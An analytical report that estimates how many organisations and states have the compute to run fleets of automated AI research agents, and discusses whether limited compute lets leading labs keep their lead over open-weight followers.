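About 2,000 organisations probably have enough chips to run a small fleet of research agents and their experiments. About 100 could run a medium fleet, and four to seven could run a large one. No published source gives these counts, so they are original calculations from incomplete data. The counts for small and medium fleets could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In the tables below, an asterisk marks original calculations.

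### Three meanings of meaningful scale

Automated research could matter because it produces something useful, matches the work of a leading laboratory's staff, or keeps up with that laboratory's AI systems. These three standards correspond roughly to the three fleet sizes.

A small fleet is enough for useful research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a new finding about training small models, at a cost of about $18,000. A small fleet could run several projects of that size at once.

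On tasks the models can do, a medium fleet produces 10,000 workday-equivalents a day, a larger quantity of work than the employees of any one leading laboratory produce. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories have around 10,000 staff combined.

A large fleet is the standard for competing with a laboratory's AI systems. Forethought argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run AI researchers that outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude. The laboratories do not seem to have reached that point. In August 2026, OpenAI was probably running only several thousand agents at a time for its researchers, which is closer to a medium fleet. The laboratories could run a large fleet if they used much more of their compute this way.

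### Chips and money for each fleet

The estimate allows 1 H100e for each workday-equivalent per day, half for running the copies and half for their experiments. The half for copies assumes about 2.5 million tokens per workday-equivalent, near the middle of the 0.8 to 8 million range for software tasks.

The other half provides 12 H100-hours for experiments per workday-equivalent, which is three times what TasteVal's small experiments used but about a fortieth of what the NanoGPT speedrun used. Leaving experiments out would make the counts too high.

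| Fleet | H100e* | Rent per year* | Purchase price* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | $2.6 million | $3–5 million |
| Medium | 10,000 | $80–260 million | $300–500 million |
| Large | 1,000,000 | $8–26 billion | $30–50 billion |

The higher rents assume $3 an hour per H100e. EconoTimes reported completed H100 rentals at $2.74 in October, and *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median list price of $3.26 for reserved H100s in November. The lower rents are for long contracts at $10 million per megawatt, the bottom of the usual range, with about 1,200 H100e per megawatt.

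The purchase prices come from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which puts a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power supply at 130 to 180 megawatts. The power per chip suggests GPUs of the H100's generation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supports the price, with an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, or $35,000 per GPU, for the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's Colossus data centre.

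Having the money does not guarantee access to chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in March 2026 that half the providers SemiAnalysis had asked for 64 H100s or H200s were completely sold out. By November, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings. These are shares of listings, not of chips, and the status of some listings was unknown. Still, a buyer of even a small fleet may have to ask several sellers.

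Buyers of medium fleets compete more directly with the laboratories. According to SemiAnalysis, the laboratories' long contracts typically cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four or five years. A medium fleet needs about 4,000, and a newcomer would more likely look for a contract of one to three years. But laboratories have been buying in that part of the market too, and they renew their contracts for older chips, so those chips don't become available to others.

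### Data on sites, clusters and spending

Nobody has published a full list of who holds how many AI chips, and each available dataset shows only part of the distribution. Epoch AI says it has no comprehensive breakdown of the owners outside the largest companies. These other owners include dozens of small cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories.

The best data on large sites come from a table by Epoch AI that gives the capacity of 56 existing and planned data centres over time. By the end of May 2026, 37 of them were running, and the smallest had about 32,000 H100e, enough for three medium fleets. Twenty-two had at least 100,000 H100e and four had at least 500,000, but none had a million. In the table's projections, three sites reach a million by November: SpaceX's Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

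The table lists only 14 owners and users for the 37 running sites, including Google, Anthropic, the Chinese company Alibaba and the Emirati company G42. These sites had about 7.3 million H100e in total, perhaps a third of the world's AI compute at the time, so many other organisations could have medium-sized holdings elsewhere.

An older Epoch AI dataset, no longer updated, covers smaller holdings better. It lists more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, and Epoch estimated that these made up 10% to 20% of the world's total GPU cluster performance in March 2025. If the dataset also included 10% to 20% of clusters by number, there were about 2,500 to 5,000 worldwide. The true number could be quite different, because the missing clusters may be larger or smaller than the listed ones, and some of the listed ones were only planned.

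In the same data, governments and universities' share of the recorded computing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their true share may be even lower, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines.

Spending on compute varies just as widely. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Either company could pay for a large fleet. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about the cost of a medium fleet on research and development compute in a year. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2023, when it spent $433 million on compute, so a company can go from affording a medium fleet to affording a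 large one within three years if its revenue grows quickly enough.

### The estimated counts

Eight organisations probably own or use at least a million H100e at the end of 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory each had about a million or more a year earlier. SpaceX should have passed a million with Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described in November as the world's largest AI data centre. The other three are Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned about 7 million H100e at the end of 2025. They rent much of this capacity to the laboratories, so some chips are counted twice.

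At the other end, the number of clusters suggests that roughly 3,200 organisations have at least 100 H100e. Many owners have several clusters, which would lower this number, but the world's stock of chips has also grown a lot since March 2025. If the count changes smoothly between these two points, the number of organisations with at least C H100e is about:

n(C) = 8 × (1,000,000 ÷ C)^0.65

Therefore, 20 times as many organisations can meet a requirement one hundredth as large. The formula gives 160 organisations with at least 10,000 H100e. It also implies that organisations with between 100 and a million H100e have about 14 million H100e in total. This is plausible, because owners other than the five hyperscalers would have about 12 million if their share has stayed at 29% and the world total is 42 million.

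Few organisations can use all their chips for research. The counts in the table assume that an organisation can divert half, so it needs twice the fleet's H100e in total. The ranges for small and medium fleets allow for anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 organisations having at least 100 H100e. The low end for medium fleets is lower than this implies, because few organisations that large can be identified by name.

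| Fleet | Total H100e needed* | Organisations* | States* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 2,000 (700–6,000) | 33 or more |
| Medium | 20,000 | 100 (30–170) | 3–24 |
| Large | 2,000,000 | 4–7 | 1–2 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the four organisations that can most clearly run a large fleet. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle may own enough chips but would have to take many of them back from customers.

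These counts cover organisations that already have chips. Others could rent them. If smaller cloud companies still hold a fifth of the world's compute, they have about 8.4 million H100e. If 5% of that came up for rent, it would be enough for 4,200 small fleets or 42 medium ones, but not for one large fleet. Renting could therefore triple the number of organisations with a small fleet, but would not increase the number with a large one.

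### Why the count of states is less certain

The number of states depends on whether governments could use chips that private companies hold on their territory. All 33 countries where the large cloud companies offer AI chips probably have enough chips for a small fleet. Many other governments could rent enough abroad for $2.6 million a year, unless export controls prevented it.

At the medium size, the low count is three states (the United States, China and the UAE), assuming that a government can use a whole machine. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the American government's El Capitan supercomputer has 22% of the computing power of Colossus, or about 44,000 H100e. The UAE only just qualifies, with about 10,000 H100e in Abu Dhabi's government cloud. China qualifies through its companies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity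 of Colossus 2, which would be about 77,000 H100e if Colossus 2 has 1.1 million.

The high count of 24 includes every country where large clouds offer chips suitable for training. Some of these countries may have fewer than 10,000 H100e, while others have far more than their governments control. In Epoch AI's table, a site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in spring 2026, one in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000, and one in Sines, Portugal, had 32,000. Microsoft uses the Portuguese site, which has about six times as much compute as Britain's Isambard-AI. Portugal could run a medium fleet there only by agreement with the companies involved or by seizing the chips.

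Only the United States clearly has enough compute on its territory for a large fleet. Chinese companies together had about a million H100e at the end of 2025, so China would have to take over most of its companies' AI chips to run one. The UAE could become the third such state. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site there will have 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028.

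### How the counts change with the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The counts for small and medium fleets come from the formula, while most of those for large fleets come from rough estimates of each company's chips at the end of 2026.

| Assumption | H100e per workday-equivalent a day* | Small* | Medium* | Large* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 4–7 |
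| 0.8 million tokens per workday-equivalent | 0.67 | 2,600 | 130 | 4–8 |
| 8 million tokens | 2.2 | 1,200 | 60 | 4–6 |
| 24 million tokens, as in the speedrun | 5.5 | 660 | 33 | 0–1 |
| Experiments as large as the speedrun's | 20.5 | 280 | 14 | 0 |
| 10% of chips diverted | 1 | 700 | 35 | 0–1 |
| All chips diverted | 1 | 3,200 | 160 | 5–8 |
| One year later, cheaper copies | 0.56 | 2,900 | 150 | 5–8 |
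| One year later, cheaper copies and experiments | 0.11 | 5,800 | 410 | about 20 |

The number of organisations and states that could run automated research depends most on how much compute the experiments need. If every workday-equivalent needed experiments as large as the speedrun's, a large fleet would need about 20 million H100e, half the world's AI compute, and nobody could run one. In the main estimate, copies and experiments use equal amounts of compute, so raising the number of tokens tenfold, from 0.8 million to 8 million, only about halves the number of organisations that could run a medium fleet.

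The share of its chips that an organisation can divert to automated research matters nearly as much. Leading laboratories already use about half their compute for research, so 50% is realistic for them. A bank or cloud company might be able to divert 10% of its chips without disrupting its business. In an emergency, a government could use an entire public supercomputer.

The last two rows assume that costs fall 13-fold a year, with a factor of 8.7 coming from needing fewer H100e. If only the copies benefit, the number of organisations able to run a medium fleet rises by about half, because experiments soon take up nearly all the compute. If experiments benefit equally, the number quadruples. If costs fell 3.4-fold instead, the number would rise to about 120 or 170, respectively. The number able to run a small fleet rises no further in the last row because the smallest machine that runs Kimi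 K3 well has about 20 H100e.

These rows hold each organisation's stock of chips constant. In practice most will buy more, which would raise the counts, but the largest buyers' stocks are growing fastest. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### Pooling compute

Several organisations could combine their chips to run a fleet of model copies that none of them could run alone. Pooling chips is easiest for running the copies, because each installation of the model fits at one site and copies at different sites can exchange text and code over an ordinary internet connection. Open weights also remove a common obstacle to cooperation, because each member can download the model and none has to share a secret one.

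Small experiments are also easy to spread across sites, since each can run at a single site. Training one large model across sites is much harder, because the chips have to combine their updates to the weights. One full exchange for a model with 2.8 trillion 16-bit parameters moves 5.6 TB, which takes about seven and a half minutes over a link of 100 gigabits a second. Sites that exchanged updates after every training step would therefore spend most of their time waiting. Developers can exchange updates less often or compress them, at some risk to the model's quality.

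Some large training runs may already use several data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites public estimates that Google trained a Gemini model on 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, across an unknown number of data centres. The paper predicts that better methods will let, for example, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000. It concludes that anyone monitoring large training runs would also have to watch smaller clusters that could be combined. Google controls its own sites and the networks between them, but a coalition might have to connect machines that were not designed to work together. Epoch AI notes that some GPU clusters lack the networking needed for the most demanding AI work even within a single site.

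Organisations and states that couldn't run a medium fleet alone could fairly easily run one together by pooling their compute. Britain's Isambard-AI, Italy's Leonardo and Poland's Helios have about 10,400 H100e in total, just enough for a medium fleet if all three did nothing else. Universities with a few hundred GPUs each could also pool enough, though it would take dozens of them.

A coalition would find it much harder to reach the top size. If each member contributed 10,000 H100e, it would need 100 members, which is about the estimated number of organisations that could run a medium fleet. A coalition of large cloud companies would need fewer members. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centres, according to Epoch AI. That would be about 780,000 H100e at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power. But CoreWeave rents these chips out, and OpenAI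 is one of its main customers.

Among states, the European Union is the most likely newcomer. Its planned gigafactories would have about 1.5 million H100e, but they are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. The €10 billion already going into AI factories and European supercomputing would buy only a little over 300,000 H100e, even if all of it went on AI data centres. All countries other than the United States and China may host around 4 million H100e now. Half of that would be enough for two large fleets, but diverting it would require nearly all of these countries to join and the American companies that own many of the chips to agree.

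A coalition led by the United States would have enough compute from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a partnership between allied governments and companies. The partnership would give the allies a share in a large fleet, but it would not add an independent actor if it relied on laboratories already counted. If those laboratories merged their research, the count would fall.

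Pooling might add one or two actors at the top size by the end of 2028. Members of a pool would have to agree on which experiments to run, who could use the results and what to do if one of them withdrew its chips.

### Published counts of models

There appears to be no published estimate of how many organisations or states could run automated AI research. The closest is a forecast of the number of large models that developers will release. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ training operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. For a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the range is 103 to 306 and the median is 165.

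Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. A developer with that many chips could also run a medium fleet. But most developers at this scale release several models. If they averaged four each, the median forecast would correspond to about 20 developers, far fewer than the estimated 100 organisations that could run a medium fleet.

The two figures are compatible because open weights let an organisation do research without training a large model. The forecast leaves out cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that have the chips but release no models of their own. They count as potential AI research actors only if they would use their chips for automated research, and most have shown no sign of planning to.

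## Whether scarce compute keeps a near-tie in a few hands

Perhaps only four to seven organisations could run a large fleet, but an organisation with few chips might stay in a near-tie by learning from the leaders, or might not need to keep up at all. Scarce compute probably keeps the contest for the best models among a few laboratories, but it does much less to limit who can use capable models or cause harm with them.

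### Why a small lead could grow

A leading laboratory can put more copies of a better model to work on its own research than its followers can. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter within the next few years, and points out that it could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the pace of progress as:

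pace = research productivity of the model × (research compute)^0.5

If a leader and a follower have equally good models but the leader has ten times the research compute, the leader progresses about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. This assumes that the rate of progress scales with the square root of research compute, in line with λ = 0.5 for parallel copies.

The paper also assumes that research productivity rises tenfold between two milestones: AI that automates machine learning engineering, and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A leader halfway between the two would work about 3.2 times as fast as a follower at the first milestone, even with equal compute. With ten times the compute as well, it would work ten times as fast. Because followers can download a model that is only a few months behind, open weights reduce the leader's advantage in model quality but not its advantage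 in compute.

A member of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, likewise expects strong returns to scale once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The group's war games usually include one leading company and a handful of close followers.

Scott Alexander makes the claim more bluntly in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they feared that anyone with a model could become a leading laboratory. Today, he writes, people with an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

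The remark is too strong if taken literally, because anyone can train a downloaded model further, and agents have found new training methods on modest budgets. It is closer to the truth if improving on a model means building a successor that can compete with the leaders' next model, because few organisations can afford the experiments and the training run.

### A four-month lead after one year

Suppose a leader starts four months ahead and then progresses three times as fast as its followers. After a year, it has made 36 months of progress at the followers' pace, while they have made 12. The gap is:

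4 + 36 − 12 = 28 months of progress at the followers' pace

The usual measures of how far open models trail would give a much smaller number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between two developers, separates the capability gap from the calendar lag, the time since the leader was as capable as the follower is now. The leader moves three times as fast as the followers and covers 28 months of their progress in 9.3 months, so the calendar lag grows from 4 months to 9.3.

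Followers in that model also learn from the leader. A simple way to include this in the example is to assume that imitation closes a fixed share, k, of the gap each month:

gap next month = gap + 3 − 1 − k × gap

| Share of the gap closed each month | Gap after a year, in months of followers' progress | Calendar lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 15 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 8 | 2.6 |
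| 50% | 4 | 1.3 |

The gap grows for as long as the leader is faster, unless followers imitate the leader. Imitation makes the gap level off at 2/k months, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. At 25% a month, the capability gap doubles while the calendar lag shrinks, so a shrinking lag does not prove that followers are catching up.

Nobody has measured k, but the past lag allows a rough guess. If open developers' own research had advanced at half the leaders' pace, imitation would have had to close about an eighth of the gap each month to keep it at four months (0.5 ÷ 4). That rate is close to the 10% row, where the gap still nearly quadruples in a year.

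Imitation also takes time. Epoch AI points out that a follower might need three months to train a model with a new method, even if it understood the method on the day of its release. In those three months, the leader in the example would make as much progress as the followers make in nine.

Theft could close the gap faster. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center argues that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, Christiano warns, China could steal a superintelligent model while AI is rapidly improving itself. A follower that stole everything after a year would erase the 28-month gap. But if the leader's chips still let it progress three times as fast, a new 24-month gap would open over the following year.

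Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American think tank RAND, examines when a lead between two economies feeds on itself. The gap in technology can grow in proportion to its own size if better AI speeds up research by more than imitation takes away. Sytsma's upper estimate for the yearly growth rate is:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Here 0.25 is the share of the leader's speedup that remains after imitation, 0.5 is the share of software progress that matters for technology as a whole, 4 is the speedup from automated research, and 1.4 is the growth rate of software efficiency when it doubles every six months. At a rate of 0.5, the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, would double about every 17 months.

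In about half of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of these. About a fifth of the simulations converged. Sytsma drew the growth rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the gap was self-reinforcing from the start in about five-eighths of the simulations. The results therefore show what follows if a lead is self-reinforcing, but give little evidence of how likely that is. The upper estimate also assumes that only the leader has automated research, which would no longer be true once open-weight models could do it.

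### Inventing, copying and training on rivals' outputs

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI considers whether developers with a tenth of a leader's compute can make up the difference by using what they have more efficiently. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

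Inventing new methods is the only way a follower could get ahead. Scarce compute encourages developers to try risky ideas for saving it, and leaders may avoid such ideas because a failed run costs them more. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, invented a more compact form of attention and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute. But OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Leaders can also run more experiments and pay staff more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for living costs.

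Some inventions are also hard to find with little compute. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), mixture-of-experts models and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, show their benefits only at large scale. A developer that could run only small tests might have rejected both.

Developers have had more success copying existing systems. Seven months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team published a rival trained with roughly half as much compute. It scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

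Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold difference in compute. It cites a finding that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value measures what followers gain only indirectly. Leaders also benefit, because they copy followers and can hire their researchers.

Training on a leader's outputs, often called distillation, helps followers most. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its R1 reasoning model into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens of them.

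Ordinary pre-training would have needed several times as much compute as distilling R1 to reach the same score on a science test, and at least a hundred times as much on a mathematics test. The savings are smaller across a broad range of skills. Ai2's Olmo 3, for instance, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was only one of the reasons.

Smaller models also keep less of the original's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may do worse outside the tests their developers targeted, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well on varied tasks. Leaders could also stop distillation by keeping their best models private.

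Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it, and that the other two methods add little. If the effective gap fell from tenfold to threefold, the leader would be about 1.7 times as fast under the square-root formula, instead of 3.2 times. A leader that started four months ahead would then be about 13 months ahead after a year, not counting any further imitation. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the answer. Its conclusion is reasonable but rests on a few case studies rather than a measurement of how much compute each method saves.

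### The steady lag so far

Open models have not fallen steadily further behind closed ones, as they should have if compute alone determined the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best public closed model at its release in 2024, according to Raschka. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind.

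*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, which they did in May 2025, and later took about five to six months to match the first strong agent models. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle.

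By the time an open model matches the first closed model of a cycle, the leading labs have released newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent period, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period. The time open models took to catch up therefore spanned about two closed releases in the reasoning period and about three in the agent period. Each release may be a smaller improvement than before, but catching up in fewer months does not show that the gap in ability shrank.

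Public comparisons also exclude the unreleased models that laboratories use privately. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic may have finished training its Mythos model 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5, the public version. Adding a similar delay to Kimi K3.1 Pro's current lag of 93 days would put the best open model about seven months behind the best private models. This somewhat overstates the gap, because open developers also take time to test and release their models.

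Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a fairly steady gap in compute. This explanation implies that the lag should grow if OpenAI and Anthropic take a much larger share of the world's chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

The record also covers few months in which AI did much of the research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled since late 2025, as METR estimates, a four-month lag behind Anthropic now represents twice as much progress as before. Although the steady lag is good evidence that imitation works, it is weak evidence that followers would keep up with a leader whose research was largely automated.

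### Diminishing returns and published findings

How much the gap matters in the long run depends on how compute translates into performance. It might stop mattering if extra compute produced smaller and smaller gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the research on this as sparse and ambivalent. It cites an argument that the gap could shrink because models with small training budgets also benefit from better chips and algorithms.

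Suppose, as an illustration, that a model's rate of avoidable errors is proportional to C^−0.1, where C is its effective training compute, and that the length of task it can do is proportional to C^0.5. A leader starts with ten times a follower's compute, and both then increase their compute a thousandfold. The difference between their error rates halves, but the difference between their task lengths grows about 32-fold. Users would then see less difference between the two models in the accuracy of translations and more in the length of research projects they can complete.

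*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI do not last. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet it did not gain a durable lead in ability. The paper attributes this mainly to better algorithms, which let followers reach the same level with far less compute. However, the leader can use the same algorithms to move ahead.

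Published findings have a similar effect. If open research added 12 months of progress to each side in the example, the leader would make 48 months of progress in a year and the followers 24. The leader would be only twice as fast, but the gap would still be 28 months.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind also disagree about how quickly returns diminish, in a November debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They discuss a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find ever better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that this happens within three years and continues through many powers of ten, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

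Erdil describes such progress as roughly ten years' worth in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. A four-month lag would then equal 80 months of progress at the normal pace. The leader could pull away without buying more chips, and followers would have little time to copy anything.

If Erdil's doubts are right, leaders would need more chips and data to keep accelerating. Their compute would still give them an advantage, but their lead would grow more slowly and rivals would have more time to imitate them. The strongest version of the near-tie argument therefore depends on a long period of rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, which nobody has yet observed.

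### Reaching a level without keeping a lead

Many goals require a certain level of ability rather than a lead over others. A hospital that wants a new drug or a government that wants to find flaws in its own software can succeed with a model that is no longer the best.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how growing compute makes a fixed level of capability easier to reach. In its scenario, a laboratory's compute quadruples each year, and half of it goes to capability research. A laboratory that starts this research a year late has four times as much compute as it had a year earlier, so it can repeat the same work with one-eighth of its total.

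The same reasoning applies to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. If its compute also quadruples each year and it uses half for research, it will match the leader's current research compute in ln(10)/ln(4), or 1.66, years (about 20 months). If it uses all its compute for research, it will need about 14 months. It could then follow the leader's path at that delay without copying anything, and imitation would shorten the delay. If its compute grew more slowly than the leader's, the delay would lengthen over time.

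*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t ...*, an essay written soon after AI 2027 appeared, makes a related point about dangerous abilities. It objects that AI 2027 and similar scenarios describe a struggle among a few laboratories and governments and almost ignore open models. AI 2027 mentions open source once, in passing. In the scenario, a closed model from February 2028 can plan the release of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trailed by a year, as the essay assumes, anyone could download a model with that ability in February 2029.

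Kokotajlo, one of AI 2027's authors, replied in the comments that a year's lag "is so long that it means irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. He thought that by then the leaders' far more capable systems could detect people planning such an attack, or limit the damage. He was not confident of this and said AI 2027 had little space for open models.

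The reply is a good reason to expect that holders of old weights would not overtake the leaders, but the weights themselves would be as dangerous as they were a year earlier. Whether they remained a threat would depend on the leaders building defences in time and using them to protect everyone, which a lead in research does not guarantee. A scenario can reasonably give open models a small part if it is about who builds the most capable AI, but it should cover what happens to them if it is about everything that AI might do to the world.

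### Who uses the models and who can cause harm

The use of open-weight models spreads much more easily than leading research. In 2024, Meta expected to have 350,000 H100s, while leading universities had only hundreds. That year NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because of the compute required, but could increase competition among products built on those models. It also warned that having many open models could give an impression of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff.

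Two years later, use has spread widely. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Customers can choose among models and hosts without owning any chips.

Harm can spread even more easily, because one attack may take only a few copies of a model. Ord's exception applies to such attackers, because people who need only a few tasks done can afford a lot of inference on each. Scarce compute offers more protection against harms that need many copies, such as attacks on thousands of networks. In either case, the calendar lag gives defenders some time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts that lag at about half a year for cyber capabilities.

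Alexander thinks a lag of about six months would give the developers of closed models time to warn of a danger and prepare for it, and expects misuse to cause limited damage at first, after which governments would act. But bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so Alexander concedes that the first attack might not come until models are capable enough to make it very deadly.
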